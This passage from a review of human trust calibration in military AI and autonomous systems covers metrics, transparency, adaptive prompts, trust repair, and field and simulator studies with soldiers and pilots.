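The second operator has by far the smallest gap but does no better than the original one, because her estimate for night missions is just above 0.80. The third badly misjudges daytime performance but, by luck, makes the right choice every time. If practice raised her own success rate to 0.82, she would stop using the system by day, when she needs it most. Testers should therefore report both the gap in each condition and the choices that follow from it.

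*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines overtrust and undertrust by comparing the system's ability with the person's own. A person overtrusts a system if she thinks it is better at the task than she is when it is actually worse, and undertrusts it if she thinks it is worse when it is actually better. By this standard, the original operator overtrusts the system at night but does not undertrust it by day, because she correctly believes that it outperforms her then.

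Testers can apply this definition without asking the operator anything, as long as they know the two success rates. But it mixes trust with self-confidence. An operator who correctly estimates the system's daytime success rate at 0.95 but wrongly believes her own would be 0.97 will refuse to use it. Okamura and Yamada would count this as undertrust, but telling her more about the system would not help, because she has misjudged her own ability.

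### How experiments measure the gap

Most experiments on calibration use cruder methods. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust and found three kinds of measure.

The most common way to check whether trust matches trustworthiness is to compare groups. If people give a reliable system higher trust ratings than an unreliable one, researchers conclude that trust is calibrated. But this shows only that people can tell the systems apart. Average ratings of 6.5 for the reliable system and 6.0 for the unreliable one would pass the test, even if 6.0 was far too much trust for the unreliable system.

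Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and capability, which is closer to resolution. Correlation has the same weakness of ignoring the overall level of trust, and it also ignores how much trust changes with capability. An operator whose estimates were 0.83 by day and 0.82 at night would have a perfect correlation with the system's success rates, and so would one with estimates of 0.99 and 0.10.

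The third method compares people's behaviour with ideal behaviour. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand images over to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability and the points on offer to work out how many images an ideal participant would hand over. Anyone who handed over more was overtrusting the aid. Only 18 of the papers used a measure of this kind. It compares trust with trustworthiness directly, but as with all behavioural measures, trust may not be the only cause of the behaviour, since some people may have handed over images just to save work.

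A weaker method is to ask people how well calibrated their trust is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did this because it had no measure of system performance, and it acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of it. The answers are hard to use because a person who overtrusts a system usually thinks her trust is about right.

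These weaknesses limit what anyone can conclude about remedies. If a training course widens the difference in ratings between a good system and a bad one, it has probably improved resolution, but trust in the bad system may still be too high. None of the studies in the survey took place in the field, and only a few recruited experts.

### Training and briefing

People adjust their trust without help, but not enough. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, participants generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but some studies found that they trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little.

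Experience alone corrects the gap slowly. The drone operator can learn that the system fails on 30% of night missions only by seeing it fail at night, so a course held entirely in daylight would not reveal the problem. A short course of night missions may also mislead her. In ten night missions, there is about a 15% chance that the system will fail at most once, which would make it look at least 90% reliable. In 30 night missions, the chance that it will look that reliable is below 1%.

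The order in which people see an aid succeed and fail also affects their trust. In one experiment in the survey, people rated an aid that dropped from perfect performance to 80% as less reliable than one that had worked 80% of the time throughout. A trainer who saves the failures for the last day may therefore push trust too low.

Telling operators the success rates is quicker. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, recommend that systems make their strengths and shortcomings clear, and that people learn about weak spots when they first start using the system. One of their examples is a targeting system that shows its user a 99% accuracy rate over land and a 22% rate of missed targets over water. These figures are far more useful than a single overall one, but they measure different things. If targets are rare, a system that misses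 22% of them can still be accurate more than 99% of the time. An operator needs the same measure for both conditions, and preferably separate figures for misses and false alarms.

The evidence for briefings is fairly encouraging. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a driving study by Khastgir and colleagues in which telling people what an automated car could and could not do raised their trust in both a more capable and a less capable car. It also reduced accidents with the less capable one. Both effects can occur together because drivers who know a car's limits can trust it more within those limits and take over outside them. An overall trust rating can't distinguish this from overtrust.

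Briefings don't always work. Stites and colleagues found that telling people about an algorithm's weakness had no effect on their trust. One study in the survey found no effect on calibration from telling people afterwards how well they or the system had done, but others found that it helped.

### Does transparency raise or improve trust?

Showing people what an AI system is doing won't always make them trust it more, although many people who design or buy these systems believe it will. A display that accurately reported a 70% success rate at night ought to lower the drone operator's trust. Razin and Alexander call the belief a myth and make the same point about any system that performs poorly. They add that explanations sometimes undermine trust even in systems that deserve it, by adding to people's workload or confusing them.

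The claim that transparency brings trust closer to what the system deserves is more defensible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on what the system shows. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish information about performance, such as the system's confidence in an answer, from information about process, such as which features of an image led to it. An operator learns roughly what she needs to know from performance information, but with process information she has to work out for herself what it implies about the chance of success, and many people can't. For example, she could learn that the drone's software looks for straight edges and still not know that it fails on three night missions in ten.

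Experimental results fit this distinction loosely. In several studies, displaying the system's uncertainty or confidence, or giving updates on its reliability, improved calibration, and an updated display worked better than a fixed one. But another study found that showing the probabilities a system assigned to its possible answers did not help people judge it. Uncertainty displays also increased workload in some experiments, and led to overtrust when they were unreliable.

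Results for explanations are more mixed. Visual explanations improved calibration in one study, while explanations of individual predictions made no difference in another. In an experiment with a robot, explanations helped people only when the robot was unreliable, perhaps because there was little to correct when it worked well. In one study, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. The researchers attributed this to information overload.

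Razin and Alexander offer another reason for such failures. Most people decide whether to trust a system from a general impression, but designers often assume they will examine each explanation critically. Simply being given an explanation can therefore reassure people, even if it is inaccurate. There is some evidence that people are less easily misled by numbers. In one study, participants given false reliability figures soon disregarded them and judged the system by its performance. They could do this only because they saw that performance, whereas the drone operator may not learn for days which vehicles the software missed.

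Transparency therefore does not reliably raise trust, and it improves calibration only sometimes. If designers can show only one thing on the screen, the evidence favours the system's success rate in current conditions over an explanation of how the algorithm works.

### Prompts when people rely too much

People stop looking at a constant display. Watching one also takes effort, which is why, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, researchers have turned to *adaptive* calibration. An adaptive system gives people information only when they seem to need it, or changes its own behaviour to suit them.

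Okamura and Yamada tested this idea online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. People who examined the photographs themselves remained right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

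The software treated a participant as overtrusting the drone if they chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had chosen it at least once at the previous two checkpoints. One group never received a prompt. The other four each received a different one: a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

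| Prompt | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Words | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Participants who received no prompt hardly changed their behaviour, although they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. This is evidence against relying on a display alone. Only the written prompt led to significantly more manual inspections than no prompt. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, whereas the other prompts gave only a general warning.

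Correct results rose from 60% to 72%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The groups, with fewer than 30 people each, were probably too small, because a gain of about that size is expected from the accuracy of people and the drone. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, a group that inspects 63% of the photographs by hand should get about 73% right, and one that inspects 22% should get about 58%. On a different measure, how well people distinguished damaged roads from sound ones, the group with the written prompt did significantly better than the group with no prompt.

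The results describe only the more competent pilots, because 78 of the 194 participants steered the drone off course and ran out of time. The analysis covered only the first nine checkpoints of the storm, so the group without prompts might have adapted later. It is also unclear whether the prompt changed anyone's trust in the drone, since some participants may simply have trusted the balloon and done what it suggested.

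The method also depends on knowing when the person is better than the machine, which Okamura and Yamada arranged in advance. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes learning this from experience. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that tries different choices and learns from the results which one works best in which circumstances. Here it produces an indicator of when to trust an AI's contribution. On three datasets, using the indicator raised the reward for good decisions by 10% to 38%. Learning this way requires feedback on whether past decisions were right, which a drone operator often lacks.

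If a system can detect when the operator would do better without it, for example at night, it could switch itself off. A prompt to the operator makes more sense when the system's estimate is only fairly certain, or when the operator may have information the system lacks.

### Repairing trust after an error

After a system makes a mistake, people may trust it less than it deserves. Researchers have tried to restore trust by having the system apologise, explain, deny the error or promise to do better, with conflicting results. In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, apologies worked better than denials, and promises and explanations worked better than apologies. But two experiments, one of them by Paul Robinette and colleagues, found that apologies had no effect.

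Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe another review with similarly mixed results. Apologies worked better soon after the error, explanations worked less well when the error was severe, and no method was consistently best.

What trust repair changes matters as much as whether it works. In one study, repair strategies made a robot seem more benevolent and honest but not more capable. This is of doubtful value for calibration, because an apology gives the operator no evidence about how the system will perform on its next mission. If the apology raises trust, it does so without making the system more trustworthy.

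Repairing trust is justified only when it has fallen too far. Suppose the drone's software fails on one daytime mission and the operator's estimate for day missions drops from 0.83 to 0.60. The system still succeeds 95% of the time by day, and she is now losing missions by refusing to use it. She needs evidence, such as the record of the last hundred day missions, or an explanation she can check, such as that the lens was dirty and the ground crew has cleaned it. If the same failure happened at night and her estimate for night missions dropped from 0.83 to 0.70, the new estimate would be accurate, and raising it would do harm.

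### Does better calibration improve performance?

Calibration is meant to help teams perform better. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) states the usual view that too much or too little trust can harm a human-AI team's performance, citing McDermott and ten Brink among others. The day-night example shows how this could happen, but few experiments have directly tested whether it does.

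In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had 28 people use simulated drones to find survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight over a larger area. The system recommended flight paths, alternating between good and poor ones every three minutes. A poor path might take a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation without looking at it, or look at it first. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 by pressing keys as they worked.

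Participants checked 81.1% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. After checking, they accepted good advice far more often than poor advice, with means of 0.71 and 0.26, which appear to be acceptances per three-minute phase rather than proportions of the advice. People accepted advice unread more often when their trust ratings were high. First impressions also had some influence. Ratings in the opening phase averaged 2.98 when the advice was good and 2.66 when it was poor, and people rejected more good recommendations during missions that had begun with poor ones.

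Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and performance. Participants located 87% of the survivors on average. Workload mattered more. People located 91% of survivors with four drones and 83% with eight, although the larger search area may explain much of the difference.

The study did not compare well-calibrated operators with badly calibrated ones, so it does not show that calibration is useless. It varied the advice and the workload, and measured how much people trusted the advice. Participants also had enough time to check most of the advice, so their trust probably had little effect on the result. Someone who reads every recommendation can reject the bad ones whatever she thinks of the system. Calibration should matter most when checking is slow or impossible, so Hartzler and colleagues plan to make future missions more demanding. The best experimental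 evidence so far that correcting overtrust helps is the modest improvement in Okamura and Yamada's pothole task.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt, who study robots for search and rescue, argue that researchers have focused too much on repairing trust after errors. They propose *satisficing* trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task. The amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission. Soldiers may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building but not enough to let it move among civilians, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

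When trust is too low for the task, the team can try to raise it through trust repair or by letting people watch the robot succeed. When people trust a robot beyond its abilities, warning them of its limits can lower their trust. Webb and Hunt's more original suggestion is to reduce how much trust the task requires through *variable autonomy*, in which a person temporarily takes more control of the robot, approving its decisions or steering it directly.

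The delegation threshold from Gambetta's account of trust shows why this can work. For the mine-clearing robot, the threshold was 90% because the loss from a failure was nine times the gain from a success. Suppose the engineer follows the robot with a hand-held detector, so that a missed mine is less likely to kill anyone. If this reduces the expected loss to four times the gain, the threshold drops to 80%. She can then use the robot on ground where she would not have let it work alone, even though her estimate of its reliability is unchanged. The extra check also takes time, which reduces the gain from a success, so the threshold would stay somewhat above 80%.

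Webb and Hunt spread the work over three stages. Before a mission, the team surveys its members' trust, learns how the robot makes decisions, and agrees on when control should pass between person and robot. During the mission, software estimates trust from behaviour and body signals and suggests a response if trust seems too low. Afterwards, the team compares the estimates with what people did, and uses simulation to test whether a different response would have worked better.

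Nobody has tested this outline as a whole. The middle stage is the weakest, because it needs live estimates of trust, which are still unreliable. Webb and Hunt suggest estimating trust from how closely a person's movements match a robot's. In an experiment with 22 people and two robots, this measure correlated with changes in trust in the robot that participants used most. That is weak evidence for relying on it during a rescue to decide whether a firefighter needs reassurance.

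Aiming for enough trust could also conflict with aiming for deserved trust. In the same experiment, the researchers deliberately cut communications, and a robot failed to respond when called. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." This distrust was reasonable, since the robot might not come when called, and it was the communications that needed repair. A system designed to keep trust above a minimum would register the distrust as a problem and try to restore the participant's trust. Webb and Hunt's proposal to give team members favourable expectations in advance carries a similar risk, since a favourable description can raise trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it.

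Variable autonomy is the most promising part of the proposal because it can work without measuring trust. A commander who knows the success rates can order the operator to let the drone's software search by day and to search herself at night. The team will then succeed in 87.5% of missions, even if the operator still believes that the system is 83% reliable day and night. This works only if she follows the order, and the order covers only differences that testers have already found. If the system also fails in fog and nobody has tested it in those conditions, the team again depends on the operator to notice the problem.

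## Testing trust with real operators in realistic conditions

Experiments on students are a poor guide to whether a drone operator in the field will notice that her system is failing. Military researchers therefore also study trust in exercises, simulators and aircraft, often with the people who will use the systems. These tests are expensive, equipment breaks during them, and researchers have published full results for only a few.

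### Choices in a field test

A test team first decides whose trust to measure. Students and online volunteers are cheap to recruit, but they don't know what the job is normally like. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who studied soldiers for the US Army, note that researchers validated the standard trust questionnaires mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. But experienced operators are scarce, and those who volunteer to try a new robot may like new technology more than their colleagues do. Testing a whole platoon, including soldiers who would not have volunteered, reduces this bias.

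Testers must next decide what participants stand to lose. It would be unethical to expose soldiers to real mines just to measure their trust, but testers can use smaller losses. If the robot misses a dummy mine, the engineer might have to clear the whole lane again, or her platoon might lose the exercise.

The timing of a trust measurement can affect the result as much as the choice of questionnaire. In the driving-simulator experiments in *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019), trust rose steadily during people's first interactions with an automated car, fell after malfunctions, and recovered as the drive went on. A tester who asked only once could have measured trust during the rise, the drop or the recovery.

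Habits can take weeks to change, so a one-day test can miss the change. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week road trial with 29 people whose cars could keep themselves in lane. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel when using the automation than when driving manually, although the pattern differed between groups.

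Asking the same questions at several points lets testers separate the causes of a change:

| When to measure | What the answer adds |
|---|---|
| Before training | What people expect from rumour, advertising and earlier machines |
| After training | How the course changed those expectations |
| After first use | Whether experience agreed with the course |
| After a failure | How far trust falls, and whether it falls only for the function that failed |
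| Some weeks later | Whether trust has recovered and habits have changed |

Finally, the team chooses a combination of measures. For the engineer, a reasonable minimum would be her estimate of the robot's success rate, her choices at calibration points, the robot's actual record in those lanes, and a rating of her workload. She might estimate that the robot will find 95 out of 100 mines in dry sand but still clear the sand by hand. The tester could infer reliance from her estimate alone or distrust from her behaviour alone. With both measures, the tester can see the mismatch and ask her about it, and may learn that her sergeant told her to clear the sand by hand.

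### Measuring the team

The engineer's trust is only one part of how well she and the robot work together. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends three further kinds of measure for human-machine teams:

- *Role clarity* is whether everyone knows who controls what, and when control passes from one to the other.
- *Situational awareness* is whether people notice what is happening, understand it and can predict what will happen next.
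- *Collaboration and communication* covers whether the necessary information reaches the right teammate in time.

Testers could pause an exercise and ask the engineer where the robot is, why it has stopped and what it will do next. These questions have right and wrong answers, and they could reveal dangers that a trust questionnaire would miss. If someone had asked the officer in the Patriot F/A-18 case beforehand what his order would do, his answer might have exposed the problem, whatever his opinion of Patriot.

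The guidebook adapts the test to the person's role. If a person approves each action, testers should concentrate on whether the display supports an informed decision. If a person only supervises, testers should check that the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and that the person responds effectively. If nobody supervises, testers should mainly check whether the system acts reliably within its commander's intent. They should also allow for stress, workload and fatigue, since a team that works well in the morning may not after a night without sleep.

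According to the guidebook, methods for testing teams assume that people respond in predictable ways that generalise to other situations, which may not be true under stress. Validating the measures also takes specialists and a lot of money.

Unclear roles can make the test itself dangerous. The guidebook describes plans for the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the plans had passed the mandatory safety reviews, experts examined them and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some procedures for passing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was possibly unsafe.

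### The US Army's six events

Mezzacappa and colleagues ran the largest published programme of this kind, for the Pentagon's trust-measurement centre. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The main systems were drones that drop munitions and four-legged robots that carry guns.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
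| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched and handled four kinds of drone, and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated drone and a simulated four-legged robot | After use |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and by night | For 11 drone users: before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
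| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot (6) | Before and after training, and after use |

The programme's strength is that most of the soldiers used the systems, or realistic simulations of them, for military tasks. The events also built on each other. The virtual environment reproduced terrain from the war game and included mistakes that operators and machines had made in earlier events. At the force-on-force exercise, four rounds of questionnaires made it possible to separate the effect of training from that of use.

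The live-fire event was the most realistic, but equipment failures disrupted it. The researchers had divided the 18 drone operators into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, a direct way to test whether trust changes with performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The six soldiers with the armed robot were supposed to go on to fire at static targets, but the robot malfunctioned, and only four managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

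Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point about soldiers' trust. That is fair, because a drone that breaks deserves less trust. But the breakages probably made the planned comparison less clear, since a group meant to see a drone do well may have seen it break instead. If soldiers' trust then fell, it would be hard to say whether they doubted the drone's aim or its sturdiness. A test team can prepare by bringing spares, asking about each function separately, and having a short questionnaire to give after any failure.

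The researchers wrote their own questionnaire with advice from an Army major and a sergeant at West Point, the US military academy. In it, soldiers chose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks in which mistakes could be fatal, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. Some questions used a rating from 1 to 5, while others were true-or-false or needed a short written answer.

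A factor analysis of the answers from three of the events produced four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second its negligence or danger, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted against the factor. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They also blamed a few confusing questions, some of which asked about two things at once.

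Their caution is justified, and it may apply to the factors as well as the questionnaire. The three events involved 67 soldiers, which is enough for only six or seven items by the rule of thumb of ten respondents per item, so another sample might well have produced different factors. Some soldiers answered more than once, but repeated answers are a poor substitute for more respondents. Still, the first three factors look like things soldiers care about, and the second is missing from most civilian questionnaires, which seldom include a question about whether a machine might kill its user.

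The researchers also lived with soldiers for a month, from before their training for the force-on-force exercise until after the battles. They used recorders and body cameras attached to uniforms to capture what soldiers said and did while planning, fighting and reviewing missions. These recordings could show what soldiers mean by trust before anyone writes more questions about it. But the 2025 paper gives no trust scores from any event, and says that fully interpreting the data depends on future funding. The programme has so far shown how to collect such data, but not whether soldiers' trust was calibrated.

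### Pilots and uncrewed aircraft in a simulator

A simulator allows more control than a field exercise but is somewhat less realistic. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in a simulated F-16 fighter cockpit. Each participant used a tablet to direct four *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed one. The mission was to destroy enemy air defences and ignore decoys.

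Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes with five possible targets in each. The system combined data from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check each aircraft's data before deciding, and they learned from a report afterwards whether they had been right. In some missions the scores were mostly accurate and in others mostly misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

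Average trust was 3.82 in the missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in those with mostly bad advice. This 1.45-point gap is much larger than the 0.32 points that Hartzler and colleagues found, using the same kind of rating, between good and poor advice in the opening phases of their tornado-rescue missions. Immediate reports of the truth probably explain part of the difference. Scielzo and Lin also gave more weight to ratings made soon after such a report, which may have widened the gap.

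Scielzo and Lin conclude that early advice anchors trust for the rest of a mission. The evidence for this is weaker, partly because the paper describes the missions inconsistently. Its design table shows bad advice throughout the third mission, but its results section describes three good recommendations followed by two bad ones. The second version fits the ratings better, because trust in the third mission did not differ significantly from trust in the mission with all good advice. If that version is correct, however, the mission that began well also had more good advice overall than the one that began badly, so people who only counted successes would also have trusted it more.

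The link between trust and performance is also doubtful. The in-mission ratings were not significantly related to performance, although the paper's discussion states that they were. Scores on a version of Schaefer's questionnaire, given after each mission, did correlate with how accurately people identified targets (0.41) and how often they followed recommendations (0.48). But these correlations combine missions with good and bad advice. Bad advice lowers trust and causes mistakes, so trust and performance would fall together even if trust had no effect on performance.

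The wrist sensors were little help in measuring trust. Only some of the pilots' heart data were usable, because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the sensors' wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes. Heart readings in the minute around each truth report differed from those in the rest of the mission by only about 0.07 standard deviations. With thousands of readings, a difference this small can be statistically significant, but it is too small to be useful for judging a pilot's trust.

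The pilots rated themselves as more inclined to trust technology (3.96 out of 5 on average) than the novices did (3.58). They were also about 17 years older on average, so their flying experience may not explain the difference. Scielzo and Lin do not report whether the two groups' trust differed during the missions, which a test team would need to know before using novices in place of pilots.

### Medics and an AI with similar priorities

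Some military decisions have no correct answer to check a machine against. In October 2025, British scientists and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) studied one such decision, which casualty to treat first, in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The trials used methods from DARPA's *In the Moment* programme, which investigates whether people delegate more readily to an AI whose priorities match their own.

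*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes a test of trust in a medical AI. The researchers first gave participants mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop computer and in virtual reality to find out their priorities, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker before the victim, or favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate, without being told until afterwards that it was an AI.

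Hiding the AI kept participants' opinions of AI from influencing the result, but it also meant that the trial measured willingness to delegate to a like-minded medic whom participants presumably took to be human. They might be less willing if they knew the medic was an AI. A follow-up could tell half the participants this from the start and compare the two groups.

Dstl's account gives neither the number of participants nor any results. Even a clear result would be difficult to use for calibration, because there is no success rate to compare with the medics' willingness to delegate. A medic who favours casualties from her own side may readily delegate to an AI that does the same, but her willingness is not a good reason to give it to her. Unlike most tests of trust, however, the trials do examine whether people object to a system's values even when it works as intended.

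### Two aviation cases

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System offers a rare chance to study trust in a system that pilots use on real flights. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls it up. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied the test pilots who helped to prove it. They explain that pilots can fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness from hard manoeuvres. A pilot in either state can't judge whether to hand over control, so pilots have to decide whether to trust the system before the flight.

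The test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided nuisance activations, in which it takes over when there is no danger, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. Both of these concern performance. Trust also depended on whether the system pulled up the way a pilot would, which is closer to what Lee and See call process. The study suggests what to change if pilots reject such a system, but because it is a case study of test pilots, it can't show how common each concern is in ordinary squadrons.

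Ho, Sadler and colleagues therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). They asked the pilots how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the fieldwork covered bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and a large survey accompanied it.

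Stories about the system matter because a pilot may fly for years without needing it. During the study, the Air Force credited the system with its first save, which kept an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. News of the save probably reached many pilots who had never felt the system take over, so a rise in their trust would not have shown that they had had good experiences with it themselves. Researchers can ask such pilots what they have heard as well as what they have seen. This evidence takes years to collect and is more useful for explaining trust than for quantifying it.

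The other case is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed AI to fly fighter aircraft in dogfights. According to Scielzo and Lin, its researchers assessed trust from how pilots used the interface to the AI and from where they looked. Tracking where pilots look makes sense when they have other work to do while the AI flies, because frequent glances at the AI could be a sign of doubt. But pilots also look up when a manoeuvre is violent or interesting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare flights in which the AI performs the same manoeuvres but pilots have different reasons to trust it. DARPA does not seem to have published the trust results, so although the method is plausible, we don't know how well it worked.

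### How the US Air Force discussed trust in 2026

By 2026 the Air Force was close to fielding some of these systems. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave general orders to a real uncrewed jet, whose software determined how to carry them out. The Air Force wants 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032. It planned to use data from the flight for software integration and further testing, but the article does not mention measuring the pilot's trust.

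People in and around the service used the word "trust" in several ways. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reported that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, told a September conference that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds to stop a swarm of drones. He described an operator who presses the button because she knows the weapon will destroy the drones cheaply and save scarce interceptors. This is trust in performance, and trials could test each part of it. But Hiatt, whose company sells such weapons, spoke of building trust, and a tester would also want to know when the operator should hold back.

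*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) quotes Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, as saying that operators must "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises. This is sensible as long as the exercises include the system's failures. Operators who practise only when the system works well will learn to overtrust it, as the Patriot crews' experience suggests.

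A test pilot of uncrewed combat aircraft raised a harder problem in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*. Pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an autonomous aircraft may do something unexpected because it has found a better solution. On the software's first flight in one of these aircraft, it only had to hold a height and speed within a set area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot stepped in and ordered a heading the team had already planned. The pilot wants a manual that teaches operators to judge surprises on their merits and states risks as probabilities, so that operators don't rely on instinct. The pilot expects that without such a manual, operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand.

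This makes takeovers even harder to interpret as a measure of trust, because a log does not show whether the turn a pilot stopped was a mistake or a clever solution. Testers could have experts decide which of an aircraft's recorded unexpected actions were sound, then replay them in a simulator and count how often operators allow the sound ones and stop the others. But operators may be too busy to judge them. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December that the mental load on operators was already overwhelming. A simulator test with one aircraft and no other duties would therefore overestimate how well operators will judge unexpected actions in combat.

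### Small samples, simulated danger and changing software

Studies with few participants can reliably detect only large changes in trust. With 11 soldiers who each answer before and after training, as in the Army's force-on-force exercise, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If the 18 drone operators at the live-fire event had formed three equal groups, a difference between two of the groups would have had to be about 1.8 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. A finding of no difference in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that trust was the same.

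Soldiers in the same platoon also talk to each other, share a sergeant and see the same machine fail. If a fraction ρ of the variation in trust comes from differences between platoons, then n soldiers from one platoon tell researchers about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

soldiers from separate platoons. With ρ at 0.1, 11 soldiers count as 5.5, and a full platoon of 30 counts as fewer than eight. Testing a few soldiers from each of several platoons would be more informative, though harder to arrange.

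A short test may also contain no failures. If a robot fails once in 100 uses and 11 soldiers use it five times each, there is a 58% chance that none of them will see it fail. Testers would then learn nothing about whether the soldiers notice failures or how failures affect their trust. Testers can stage a failure, but staging too many would make the soldiers think the robot is less reliable than it is.

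Simulated danger changes behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, even if trust stays the same. Suppose the engineer thinks the robot has an 80% chance of success. In an exercise, a failure might be about as bad for her as a success is good, so the delegation formula sets the threshold for using the robot at 50%, and she uses it. With real mines, a failure might be nine times as bad as a success is good, which raises the threshold to 90%, so she clears the lane by hand. But if she is also under fire, clearing by hand may be so dangerous that the threshold falls to 40%, and she sends the robot. The exercise can't show which of these she will do, because it changes how good her alternatives are as well as how bad a failure is.

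Software updates can make findings about operators outdated, along with the system's test results. Analysis of the Army's recordings was still under way in 2025, and a manufacturer can replace a drone's software several times while researchers transcribe what soldiers said about the old version. Repeating a three-week exercise after every update is impractical, but testers could run the same short set of simulated missions, with a few calibration points, with some operators after each major change. They should include operators who knew the earlier version. An engineer who learned that the robot misses mines in wet clay may keep clearing clay by hand long after an update has fixed the detector, while a newcomer who has read only the new test results will send the robot.

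## Objections to relying on trust scores, and the replies

Suppose a colonel has to decide whether engineers may use a mine-clearing robot without rechecking its lanes by hand. His staff show him the robot's test results and the average trust score, 5.6 out of 7, that soldiers gave the robot after using it in a three-week exercise. Critics of trust research have offered several reasons to be wary of such a score. Some are reasons to ignore it altogether, while others only limit what the colonel can conclude from it.

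### Trust as a folk concept

One objection is that "trust" renames behaviour without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticise "folk models" in engineering psychology, which are everyday ideas that researchers treat as scientific. They argue that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result can prove it wrong, and that people soon apply it to situations it has nothing to do with. The paper's main example is complacency, the supposed tendency to stop paying attention to a reliable machine. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend studying how people perform instead of guessing at their states of mind.

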